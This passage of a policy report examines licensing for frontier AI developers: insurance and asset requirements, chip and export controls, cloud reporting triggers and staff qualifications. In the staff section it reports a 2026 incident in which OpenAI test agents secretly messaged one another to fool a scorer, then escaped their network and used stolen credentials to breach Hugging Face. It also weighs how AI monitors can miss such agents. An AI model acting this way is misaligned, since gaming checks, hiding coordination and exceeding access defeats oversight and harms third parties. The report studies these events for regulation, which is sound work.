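In 2025, Trout considered which developers could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion, roughly the most insurance that any single company can buy. He concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could, because each has assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't. He was uncertain about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might be able to raise the money if their investors stayed calm. Both are now much larger, so his figures are out of date, but startups would still struggle to survive such a liability.

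Much of an AI startup's value lies in its algorithms, reputation and staff. A company worth $60 billion may be worth very little within days if its model causes a disaster and its best researchers leave. An asset test for AI should therefore count assets that would keep their value after an accident, such as cash, government bonds and perhaps data centers, and ignore the company's market value.

Trout doubts that a shortage of assets is the industry's main problem. He thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash. In his view, the race for market share and the overconfidence of founders matter more. This is only an intuition, but it is plausible, and it counts against asset minimums in particular. Insurance might still help, because an insurer that isn't competing for market share can insist on precautions that a developer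 would rather postpone.

### What insurers offered in 2025 and 2026

However, insurers have mostly moved away from covering AI risks. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators to let them exclude AI-related damage from general liability policies, which cover businesses for injuries and property damage. According to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, regulators approved more than 80% of the requests. The law firm Fenwick says the organization that writes the American industry's standard policies introduced an exclusion for generative AI in January 2026. In November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) warned brokers that such exclusions were spreading and that most of their clients hadn't checked for them.

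These exclusions mainly affect ordinary businesses that use AI, but developers also have trouble buying enough cover. Semafor reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained some insurance for new AI risks through the broker Aon, perhaps as much as $300 million, although the amount was in dispute. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance didn't fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors. EconoFact reports that some AI companies have considered "self-insuring", which means setting aside investors' money for claims. This is an asset requirement the company imposes on itself, and victims could still go unpaid if it spent the money.

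Some insurers sell AI policies. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 insurance products and exclusions with 55 kinds of AI threat. Fourteen of the products offered explicit AI cover. Munich Re, for instance, has insured companies since 2018 against models that become less accurate over time, and other insurers cover false statements by chatbots or fraud using faked videos. The study relied on what insurers advertise, so it probably overstates what they would pay.

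Most of these products cover everyday AI failures, not the harms that motivate licensing proposals. Trout notes that existing policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. If a licensing law simply required "liability insurance," a company could meet the requirement with a policy that covers a chatbot's bad advice but not a cyberattack on the power grid.

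### Proposals for compulsory AI insurance

Trout, who works at an AI insurance company but did this research with other funding, compares two ways to make insurance compulsory. The weaker one would require many companies to carry about $100 million in coverage for a wide range of harms. Insurers would probably compete to sell this coverage, exclude catastrophes if the law let them, and wait to learn the risks from claims.

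He prefers to require insurance coverage of around $2 billion or more, and only from the few developers at the frontier. The policy would have to cover a list of catastrophes, with no exclusions for any of them. Companies could not use a "captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because a captive has little reason to challenge its parent. The insurer would also need a strong credit rating. The $2 billion would pay for only part of a catastrophe, but an insurer that could lose that much on a handful of customers would have to study them closely before anything went wrong.

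Companies may be unable to buy the required insurance. Insurers told Trout they might cover a few hundred million dollars for a yearly premium of 6 to 10% of the coverage limit, but he expects the market to fail somewhere above $500 million and well before $2 billion. If a license required insurance that nobody sold, the requirement would be a ban. Even if the insurance were available, a few insurers could decide who gets a license by refusing coverage, without the written reasons or appeals that a government agency would normally have to provide.

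Trout proposes encouraging AI developers to form a mutual, an insurance company owned by its customers, and threatening to make insurers provide joint cover if the developers don't. The nuclear industry has both kinds of insurer. American Nuclear Insurers, which sells the compulsory liability cover, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. A mutual of AI developers could borrow its members' researchers and would return any surplus to the members. But it would also have to refuse cover to any member that was careless, which could be awkward with perhaps five or six members.

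Trout reports an objection from the legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff that cyber insurers have struggled to price the risk of individual companies, and that AI will be harder. He replies that insurers can require specific precautions even when they can't price them, as cyber insurers did with two-step logins. They can also charge larger operations more, which would at least discourage hasty expansion. This is a fair reply for security, where good precautions are known. But it doesn't answer Shavell's concern about care that insurers can't observe, so a large deductible would be a sensible addition. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, would go further and have the insurance pay only after the developer had lost everything it owned.

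### Harms too large for any fund

According to Sellers, Anthropic warned investors in 2026 that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what the insurance industry can cover. Trout reports that all American property and casualty insurers together had about $1.1 trillion in spare funds in 2023, and they also need that money for hurricanes and fires.

Even the richest companies are judgment-proof against a $1 trillion catastrophe, meaning they could not pay the full damages. Suppose a precaution reduces the probability of such a catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. The precaution is worth $100 million to society. But a company can lose no more than its assets, so the precaution is worth only $50 million to a company with $500 billion in assets and $2 million to one with $20 billion. Regulators can't fix this by raising the capital or insurance requirement for a license to cover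 the full harm, because no applicant could meet it.

Losses may also arrive together, which Leung and colleagues consider the clearest new problem in AI insurance. Insurers normally rely on most of their customers not having an accident in the same year. But thousands of businesses build on the same few models, so a fault in one model could lead all the businesses that use it to file claims at once.

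The whole nuclear industry shares the cost of a reactor accident, with $16 billion available for damages. Eight AI companies could match that sum by promising $2 billion each, which would also give them a reason to watch one another. But a company can keep that promise only if it has the money when an accident happens. Reactor owners can usually keep selling electricity after an accident elsewhere, whereas an AI disaster might lead governments to shut down similar models and investors to abandon the whole industry just as the payments fell due. The companies would therefore have to put some of the money into a fund in advance.

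Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes applying another part of the nuclear model to AI. Only developers would be liable for defined catastrophes, whether or not they had been careless, and the law would cap the amount. The cap makes the risk easier to insure. A cap well above what a developer could pay need not weaken its incentive to prevent harm, since bankruptcy already limits its liability. The government would probably end up paying for losses above the cap, and Trout suggests elsewhere that it could charge developers for that protection according to their risk.

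Capital and insurance requirements don't replace technical standards. Shavell lists direct safety regulation and criminal penalties among the remedies for judgment-proof firms, and neither depends on how much a firm owns. Safety rules can make a developer take a known precaution, but they don't make it pay for the risk that remains, so it may still build too much. An insurer can charge for that risk, up to the limit of the policy.

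### Universities, nonprofits and startups

A premium of 6 to 10% on $2 billion of cover, if anyone sold it at that price, would be $120 million to $200 million a year. Google could afford that, but it would exceed Cohere's annualized revenue, which was about $100 million in May 2025. Trout would limit the requirement to the largest developers, and suggests that if it did apply to smaller ones, the required amount could depend on how much they do.

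Startups have an advantage over universities and nonprofits because they expect to make money. Shavell points out that a firm able to borrow against its future profits can buy insurance before it earns anything, so a fair premium shouldn't keep out a project worth its risks. A university that trains a model to study disease may create great benefits, but most go to other people, and the university can't borrow against those. The premium could therefore stop a project that society would be willing to pay for.

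American nuclear law exempts nonprofit educational institutions from the insurance requirement for their research reactors. The government covers their liability above $250,000, up to $500 million. This is reasonable because university reactors are tiny compared with power plants. But a university's AI model could be as capable as a company's, and universities are more likely to publish the weights. An exemption for AI should therefore depend on what the model can do, and the government should pay the insurance premium for worthwhile projects that are too dangerous to exempt.

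The cash and shutdown tests are much easier to apply to everyone, because their cost depends on the size of the organization rather than the worst thing that could happen. A small laboratory might need to set aside a few million dollars to keep its weights secure and close down properly. An applicant that couldn't raise that much would probably struggle to protect a dangerous model while still in business.

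## Hardware controls and the detection of unlicensed training

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips, which are easier for a government to find than code or expertise. A licensing law could require applicants to keep these chips in secure buildings. It could also require a separate license to buy or rent a large cluster of chips networked to work on one job. To find developers that never applied, the authority could search the records of chip sellers and of cloud providers, which rent out computers in their data centers.

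### Secure buildings and owned hardware

A requirement for secure facilities mainly protects the model weights. The examiner would ask where the chips are, who can enter the building, who repairs the machines and what happens to discarded drives. A developer that rents its chips can get most of the answers from its cloud provider.

A law could go further and require applicants to own a minimum amount of hardware, but this would do very little for safety. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had access to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and that Anthropic probably had access to more than 1 million. Both rent most of their chips from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a high enough minimum would exclude two of the leading developers. Meta, which owned roughly a tenth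 of the world's AI compute, would pass easily. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. An ownership rule would credit those chips to xAI, although Anthropic decides what to train on them.

When an AI company owns its hardware, fewer outsiders have access to the machines, and an inspector deals with only one company. But a large cloud provider may well guard its buildings better than a startup could, and it can cut off a customer that loses its license.

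Requiring applicants to own their chips would be expensive for small firms. If H100s run at about 40% of their top speed, a training run of 10^25 operations takes 7 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips for a month. Renting them at $3 per chip-hour would cost $21 million, while buying 10,000 chips at around $30,000 each would cost $300 million. A better rule would ignore ownership and require the applicant to show that it or its provider can keep intruders away from the chips and shut them down in an emergency.

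### What existing American law allows

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memo from the Institute for Law & AI, examines a proposal for the US government to track and license both AI hardware and the creation of frontier models, and to license the models' release. It concludes that the full scheme would need a new statute, but that several existing laws could support parts of it.

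| Existing power | What the government could do with it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Demand reports on training; in theory, reserve scarce chips for companies that meet its conditions | No president has used the power to allocate goods since the Cold War |
| Export Administration Regulations | Require a license to send chips abroad | Sales within the United States are outside the rules |
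| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Make cloud providers check foreign customers | The deal must involve a foreign country or person |
| Conditions on federal contracts and grants | Make recipients report chip purchases or follow safety rules in training | A company can turn down the money |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Reach settlements that require better security and outside audits | The commission must find an unfair or deceptive practice, one company at a time |

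President Biden used the Defense Production Act in an executive order to make developers report on their training runs and safety tests, and the Commerce Department was collecting these reports by January 2024. President Trump revoked the order a year later.

Reserving chips for approved companies would come closest to a hardware license. Commerce would publish its conditions, and developers that failed them would wait for chips behind those that met them. The Institute for Law & AI calls this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the act and thinks it unlikely. The other powers give the government little control over an American company that buys chips for a data center in Texas and takes no federal money, so filling that gap would require a new statute.

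### Export licensing

The United States licenses access to advanced chips abroad. The seller applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency in the Commerce Department, and shipping without a required license is illegal. Although the seller holds the license, officials mostly seek information about the buyer.

Applying for a license for every shipment is slow, so BIS also offers a validated end-user authorization, which lets sellers ship to an approved buyer without separate licenses. BIS created the program in 2007 for customers in China and opened it to data centers in 2024. A data center operator had to disclose its owners and customers, describe its physical and computer security, admit American inspectors and report regularly on its chips. A committee from several departments decided on each application, and the applicant's record of compliance was one factor. The authorization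 is the closest thing in American law to a company license for AI hardware, because it covers later purchases and BIS can withdraw it.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to extend this approach to most of the world. Its AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into tiers and limited how many chips most of them could import. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, buyers willing to accept security measures would have had access to large clusters. Most of the rule was due to apply from May 15, 2025. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), the Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments. BIS did not formally withdraw the rule until November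 2026, and the exchange of chips for security measures was never tested.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also changed the rules for China, replacing a presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review. The exporter must certify that American customers have enough of the chip, that making more for China won't use up factory capacity they need, and that a laboratory in the United States has tested the chip's performance (Federal Register, 2026). The recipient must also show "sufficient security procedures", which is the only one of these conditions that concerns how the buyer behaves. A government can license hardware for reasons that have little to do with safety, and this rule protects American supply at least as much as it guards against misuse.

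Congress may soon overrule it. Republican Jim Banks introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) in April with three Democrats and two other Republicans. The bill would require a license for every sale of advanced AI chips to companies based in China, Russia and several other countries, and would cancel existing licenses. At least 30 days before approving a sale, the Commerce Department would have to send two congressional committees the application, the number of chips, the buyer's name and a certification that the buyer does not and will not support its country's military.

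Officials would have to refuse every application for the most powerful chips. The threshold is a "total processing performance" (TPP) of 21,000. TPP is how many trillion operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, while chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation exceed the threshold. Less powerful chips would also be banned until 14 days after the Commerce Department sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. The bill sets no deadline for that strategy, so the department could prolong the ban by not finishing it.

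WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported in July that Banks had added the act to the Senate's annual defense bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales*, reports that on December 3 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to attach the act and two other chip bills to the final package. The act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress still had to vote on the package.

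The bill is more useful as a model for licensing AI companies where it says who can skip a license. A "trusted United States person" could send chips to its own data centers in most countries without applying each time. To qualify, a company would have to:

- secure its buildings, computers and remote access, and its procedures for repairing and discarding chips
- keep at least half of its computing power in the United States
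- have no more than 10% of its ownership in the hands of entities based in countries of concern
- check its customers
- pass a yearly audit or, if the regulations allow it, simply attest that it complies

The bill also includes a preference for chips from factories that support American manufacturing, which is industrial policy. A domestic license for large clusters could directly adopt most of the other provisions. The choice between an audit and an attestation matters a lot, because an attestation is only the company's word.

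Gaps in the definitions used for export licensing have repeatedly let chips through. After BIS restricted the A100 and H100 in October 2022, Nvidia modified them to fall just outside the rule and sold the new versions to China. BIS took a year to close the gap. Companies have also disputed how far the rules reach. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need licenses too. Chinese firms may have bought chips through such subsidiaries for 18 months, although Trump administration officials dispute that there was ever a gap. A domestic hardware license would face similar problems with redesigned chips and subsidiaries, but the government could inspect buildings in its own country.

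### Customer checks by cloud providers

Because so many developers rent chips, sales records alone won't identify who is training a model. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks check who opens an account. Providers would find out whether each customer was foreign and, if so, collect details such as the customer's name, address, source of payment and internet addresses. Foreign companies that resell the providers' services would have to do the same. Providers would also have to report any deal with a foreign entity that could result in an advanced AI model usable for cyberattacks.

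The proposal was meant to track foreign developers, so it would not have detected an American company training without a license. A licensing law would need to extend the checks to all customers and require providers to ask for a customer's license before renting out a large cluster.

The proposed trigger is also hard to apply, because the provider has to guess what the customer will build. The provider can see how many chips the customer uses and for how long, but usually not the customer's code or data. A trigger based on chip-hours would be clearer. For a threshold of 10^25 operations, the provider would report a customer that used 7 million H100-hours.

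A developer could avoid such a trigger by splitting the work. Suppose it uses 10,000 chips at one provider for three days, then copies the half-trained model to a second provider and continues there, and so on through ten providers. Each provider sees only about 700,000 chip-hours. This takes the developer little extra effort because the weights are easy to copy. A second trigger, for anyone who rents more than a few thousand networked chips at once, would catch it.

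To avoid both triggers, the developer would have to rent 1,000 chips from each of ten providers and train on all of them at the same time. This is much harder, because the chips constantly exchange results during training and links between distant data centers are slow. Developers have trained smaller models this way by exchanging results less often, so the difficulty may not last. Some work, such as generating synthetic data and much of reinforcement learning, does not need fast links.

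A company could split its computing among several providers to avoid a report, as bank customers have done with cash deposits. American law makes it a crime to split deposits for this purpose. The obvious remedy is to send all the reports to one office that adds them up, but the office would need to know which customers are really the same company, so providers would have to find out who owns each customer. Lower reporting triggers would also help, but they would cause more false alarms. A company that runs a popular chatbot can use as many chips to answer its users as another uses to train a model, and the number of chip-hours doesn't distinguish the two.

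Cloud checks also miss companies that own their chips, including Google, Meta and xAI. These companies are easy to find by other means, but an unknown developer could buy chips and put them in its own building. The authority would therefore also need chip sales records and a requirement that owners report resales, since used chips still work well.

### Rented chips abroad

A company that can't get chips or a license at home can rent a cluster in another country. Until November 2026, American export rules mostly allowed this. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS took the view in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, so a Chinese developer that could not import a chip could rent the same chip abroad.

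The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since November 19, narrows this gap. Sellers now need a license to supply a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. If a data center takes on such customers after the sale, its owner or operator needs a license, and centers that already serve them have 90 days to get one. Separately, most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license because of the risk that chips will be diverted, but American companies there are exempt if the seller files reports.

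"Significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million, or about 760 H100s. At 40% of top speed, such a cluster would need about a year to perform 10^25 operations and ten years for 10^26. The limit is quite strict for a single site, but it applies to each data center or group of linked ones, not to each customer. A Chinese developer might stay below it by renting 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources and work as a unified whole. This description leaves it unclear whether sites become linked when only the customer connects them.

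The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what people see in online shops and on social media. Epoch AI notes that Instagram's recommender systems are large transformers, the type of network behind language models, and run on the same kinds of chip. A data center operator would have to rely largely on the customer's account of whether it was running a recommender system or a language model.

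The November rule would do little about an American developer that rented computing power abroad to avoid a license at home, because it targets customers from embargoed countries. A licensing law could reach that developer through its American offices or when it offered the model to American users. If a developer had neither American offices nor American users, the government could use the same legal method as BIS and allow chip exports only to data centers that ask every large customer for a license. This would work only as long as most good AI chips depended on American technology, and other governments might object to American licensing rules applying on their territory.

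### Whether licensing can be enforced

*Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, a 2023 essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, argues that no arrangement of this kind can work for long. Malicious developers will not apply for licenses, so the government has to monitor data centers to find them. As training gets cheaper, the monitoring has to cover smaller customers in more countries. Eventually too many people can afford to train a dangerous model for anyone to police them, so licensing would "at most, buy a few years of time".

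Kapoor and Narayanan's evidence is that the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, and that Falcon, one of the best open language models of 2023, took only 384 A100 chips and 60 days to train. They put Falcon's cost at under $1 million, but that holds only near the bottom of the price range they give, $1.44 to $4.10 per chip-hour. At the top, the cost is about $2.3 million. Even at full speed, those chips could have performed only about 6 × 10^23 operations in that time, a sixteenth of the EU's threshold, so Falcon would not have needed a license under any of the compute thresholds proposed since. The trend matters more than the example, and it has been worse for licensing than they assumed. The image classifier's training cost fell about 1.7-fold a year, while the later estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls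 sixfold a year.

Supporters of licensing can argue that large training runs need too many chips to hide. Epoch AI estimates that sellers had delivered the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were operating. Google owned about a quarter of the world total. The five best-supplied frontier developers together probably used less than half, and the rest is spread among other AI companies, recommender systems and many other uses. The authority therefore could not watch only those five developers.

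The table shows what training runs of different sizes would need, again at 40% of top speed and $3 per chip-hour.

| Training run | H100s needed for three months | Rental cost | Share of the world's operating AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 325 | $2 million | 0.002% |
| 10^25 operations | 3,250 | $21 million | 0.02% |
| 10^26 operations | 32,500 | $210 million | 0.2% |
| 10^27 operations | 325,000 | $2.1 billion | 2% |

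The supporters are right about a run of 10^27 operations, which would occupy a data center slightly larger than Colossus 1 for three months. Very few companies could supply or pay for a data center that size. The supporters are probably right about 10^26 too. The 32,500 H100s for such a run would use about 36 megawatts, based on the ratio of power to chips in OpenAI's data centers. That is as much as 30,000 American homes use, and a cloud provider knows who its customers of that size are. Still, the world had enough chips at the end of 2025 for nearly 500 runs of 10^26 operations at once. An authority would find an unlicensed one among them only if providers kept good records and their governments cooperated.

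Customer checks should find a company that uses 10^25 operations to train a model and does nothing to hide it, but a company determined to avoid detection could split the work or go abroad. At 10^24 operations and below, Kapoor and Narayanan are right, because training takes only a few hundred chips. That many fit in an ordinary server room, and many universities and mid-sized companies have them.

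Each capability then moves down the table as the computation it requires falls. If that requirement falls sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10^27 operations today would take 10^25 in a little over two and a half years, so Kapoor and Narayanan's "few years" is about right for any given capability. The strength of this objection depends on what happens in the meantime. Two and a half years could be enough to repair a lot of software that a new model can attack, but it is probably not enough to prepare for an engineered virus.

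Some developers are also easier to find than the size of their final training run suggests. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 operations, yet it had access to a million or more chips, partly because inventing better methods takes many experiments. A company that copies known methods can skip most of those experiments. Hardware records, like spending thresholds, therefore make it easier to find the first developer to reach a new capability than to find its imitators.

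The objection that offenders won't apply for a license applies to every kind of license, including driving licenses. It is most serious for criminals and hostile governments, who don't need customers. A company that wants to sell its model can't hide it for long, and without a license it would have trouble finding investors, staff and a cloud provider. Much of the case for licensing concerns careless companies that sell their models, and the authority doesn't need to search every data center to find them.

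### Published model weights

Hardware controls are weakest once a developer has published a model's weights. Anyone can then download the model, and running it or training it further takes a tiny fraction of the original compute. Someone could remove its safeguards on a few rented chips without setting off any plausible reporting trigger. Epoch AI describes open models such as DeepSeek's as not too far behind the best closed ones in quality.

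Export rules don't fill this gap. As the Institute for Law & AI explains, they generally exempt software that its developer has made freely available to the public. The November 2026 rule also removed the Biden administration's separate control on model weights. A license for releasing weights could stop an American developer from publishing a dangerous model, provided the examiner tested it first. But a developer in a country without such a license could still publish a similar model, which Americans could download and run on hardware they already own.

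## Staff qualifications and violation records

A licensing authority can ask who holds the important posts at an AI company, and how the company and its managers have behaved in the past. These questions matter because secure chips and good insurance are of little use if nobody at the company notices a misbehaving model, or if the person who notices has no power to stop it.

### How other industries check people

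Only supervised trainees and people with a personal license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may work the controls of an American nuclear reactor. The regulations in eCFR's *Operators' Licenses* require applicants to pass a medical examination, a written examination and an operating test. Applicants must first have made at least five significant changes to a reactor's power or reactivity, at the plant or on a simulator that copies it. The plant's owner may write and grade the written examination if the NRC approves it first. Applicants who fail can reapply after two months, after six months if they fail a second time, and after two years for each later failure.

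A nuclear reactor operator's license covers one plant and lasts six years, or until the operator leaves their employer. According to eCFR's *Licenses*, operators must pass an operating test every year and work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can take away an operator's license for misconduct, but the plant's owner holds a separate license and stays responsible for the plant.

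Airline regulation focuses on specific management posts. eCFR's *Management personnel required for operations conducted under part 121 of this chapter* says an airline must normally have full-time staff in five posts: director of safety, director of operations, director of maintenance, chief pilot and chief inspector. If one of them leaves, the airline must tell the FAA within 10 days. The director of operations needs an airline pilot's certificate and at least three years of relevant management experience within the past six years, according to a summary by the Allied Pilots Association, a union.

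The rule reproduced in LegalFix's *Designation and responsibilities of required safety management personnel* gives an airline's "accountable executive" ultimate responsibility for safety. That person must also control the airline's money and staff, so the airline can't put all the blame on a safety director who had no budget.

British financial regulators approve senior managers by name. They check whether a candidate for a post such as chief executive is honest, competent and financially sound. Each manager has a written list of responsibilities, and if the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can fine the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2023 a regulator fined the former chief information officer of TSB, a bank, £81,620 over a 2018 computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts.

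Britain is now loosening these rules. Since April 2026, a firm that unexpectedly loses a senior manager has had 12 weeks to apply for approval of a replacement, who can do the job while the regulator decides, according to Forvis Mazars' *PS26/6*. The government also plans to require advance approval for far fewer posts, according to the Financial Conduct Authority. At an AI company, an unapproved manager could oversee almost all of a three-month training run in those 12 weeks.

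### The posts that matter in an AI company

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its AI agents, models that use software tools with little human direction, could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent had to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, used a shared software repository as a message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, many of them about how to fool the automatic scorer.

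About 700 of these agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. KQED reports that they had exploited an unknown flaw and moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access, and that they used stolen credentials to break in. Hugging Face said the intruders accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

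The attack described in Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) began on Saturday, July 11, and OpenAI was not aware of it at the time. A nuclear plant, by contrast, must have a licensed operator at the controls whenever the reactor is running. An AI license could similarly require that a named person be on duty during every large training run or agent test, with the authority to stop it.

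Examining that person would be harder. The NRC's retraining rules list 27 maneuvers and malfunctions, from a routine startup to a broken steam line, and operators practice those that apply to their plant. A similar list for AI would be mostly guesswork, although agents that communicate in secret would now belong on it. Models also change every few months, so a license tied to one system, as a reactor operator's is, would soon be out of date.

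The airline rule is easier to adapt. An AI developer could name an accountable executive who controls its computing budget, a director of safety who doesn't also run research, and a head of security responsible for the model weights. It would have to report any vacancy within 10 days. In May 2024 the two leaders of OpenAI's team for controlling future AI systems resigned within hours of each other, and the public found out from their social media posts. Under a notice rule, a regulator could at least have asked them why they left.

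Advance approval is probably worth the delay only for the accountable executive and the director of safety. The Chinese draft calls for specialists in several fields but does not make any of them personally responsible for stopping dangerous work. Copying the airlines' experience requirement would be a mistake for now, because few people have managed the safety of frontier models and nearly all of them have worked for the existing developers. The requirement would make it hard for a new company to hire anyone eligible and would exclude people with long experience in nuclear or aviation safety.

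### Headcount and AI workers

Airlines must have "sufficient" qualified staff, and the number of mechanics is a good indicator of how many aircraft an airline can maintain. Headcount is a much weaker guide in AI, because agents now do much of the coding and research at frontier developers. A company with 50 employees might run experiments that once needed 500. Its safety team could also be more productive, but that is harder to verify.

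For METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, three people spent six days at OpenAI's offices and analyzed about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. They could do this only because AI agents read most of the material, using computing that METR valued at about $400,000. METR warns that these AI analysts were often unreliable. Commenters on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, point to a case in which one analyst failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious. They also note that METR mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the incident.

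An examiner therefore shouldn't count a thousand monitoring agents as a thousand inspectors. If they are copies of one model, they are likely to miss the same things, and they may be too lenient toward a model that resembles them. The examiner would learn more by hiding a simulated rogue agent among thousands of ordinary ones and measuring how long the company takes to stop it. The NRC's minimum number of shifts also suggests that people who supervise AI monitors should regularly read raw transcripts, or they may lose the ability to tell when a summary is wrong.

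A minimum headcount still makes sense for one purpose, keeping a post staffed at all times. A week has 168 hours, so this takes at least five people working 40 hours each. A safety team of three can't do it, however many AI agents it has.

### How regulators use past conduct

Regulators differ mainly in how much discretion they have over an applicant's record. American law has examples of both loose and strict rules.

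| Rule | How far back | Evidence needed | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility test for federal contractors | Recent performance, plus certain findings from the past five years | The contracting officer's judgment | Show that the problem is fixed |
| Debarment from federal contracts | No single period | A conviction, a civil judgment or a preponderance of the evidence | Usually ends within three years, or earlier if owners or managers change |
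| Validated end users in export control | No fixed period | A committee's judgment of the compliance record | At the committee's discretion |
| Character of a nuclear license applicant | No fixed period | Evidence of conduct that bears directly on the license | Reforms and new managers |
| Disqualification from private securities offerings | Usually five or ten years | A conviction, court order or regulator's order | Wait, or get a waiver |

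Before awarding a federal contract, an official must find that the company is "responsible", which includes having a satisfactory record of performance and integrity. If the company has recently performed very badly on a contract, the official presumes that it isn't responsible unless it shows that the causes were beyond its control or that it has corrected them. This is close to how a license works, because the company doesn't get the contract if the official still has doubts. Debarment is broader and excludes a company from nearly all new federal contracts.

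The export committee has even more discretion. Approving a data center as a validated end user takes a unanimous vote, so one department that distrusts the applicant's compliance record can block the approval.

In nuclear licensing, the best-known character dispute followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Prosecutors charged the company that ran the plant with falsifying leak measurements before the accident, and in 1984 it pleaded guilty to one count and did not contest six others. The NRC nevertheless let the undamaged reactor restart in 1985, after a reorganized company with new managers took over. The NRC has a more formal process for the individuals who operate reactors. It considers notices of violation and letters of reprimand when an operator applies to renew a license, but its criteria for a first license cover only health and the examinations.

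Securities law leaves the least to judgment. One rule bars a company from using the most popular exemption for raising money privately if the company, one of its executives or a large shareholder has a conviction or order on the rule's list. Most of the listed convictions count for five years if the company was convicted and ten if an individual was. Anyone can look up whether the rule applies, but it can miss serious misconduct that was settled without a listed order.

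The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences draft includes past conduct in its rules for suspending and revoking permits, but not in its entry requirements. Under Article 28, the AI office may suspend the permit of a company that breaks the law and has a major security incident, repeated incidents or repeated administrative penalties. The office sets a deadline for corrections. If the company misses it, or has another incident or penalty after the suspension, the office may revoke the permit.

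Giving a company one chance to improve is sensible, but the draft doesn't define "repeated" or say over what period penalties count. Two small fines ten years apart might qualify. A company with 50 products will also collect penalties faster than a company with one, even if its products are just as safe. A better rule would count only penalties from the last few years and give more weight to serious breaches.

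### An illustrative calculation

How much a violation should count depends on how common violations are among safe companies. Suppose 1,000 companies apply for a license and 10% of them are unsafe. Suppose also that 40% of the unsafe companies and 10% of the safe ones have a recorded violation. (All these figures are invented.)

| | Recorded violation | Clean record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe companies | 40 | 60 | 100 |
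| Safe companies | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

The chance that a company is unsafe is then:

with a violation: 40 ÷ 130 = 31%

with a clean record: 60 ÷ 870 = 7%

A company with a violation is three times as likely to be unsafe as the average applicant (31% versus 10%), but it is still more likely to be safe than not. Safe companies outnumber unsafe ones nine to one, so even a low rate of violations among them produces more violators than the unsafe group does. If the authority refused everyone with a violation, it would turn away 13% of applicants, and 69% of those would be safe. It would also license 60% of the unsafe companies.

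The violation is more useful for deciding whom to inspect. If a thorough inspection identifies 80% of unsafe companies, inspecting the 130 violators would find 32 unsafe companies, or about one for every four inspections. Inspecting applicants at random would find about one for every 12 or 13 inspections.

Counting only serious violations makes refusal easier to justify. If 30% of 100 unsafe companies and 2% of 900 safe ones had a serious violation, 30 of the 48 companies with violations (62.5%) would be unsafe. But the other 70 unsafe companies would pass this check, so the authority would rely more on its other tests.

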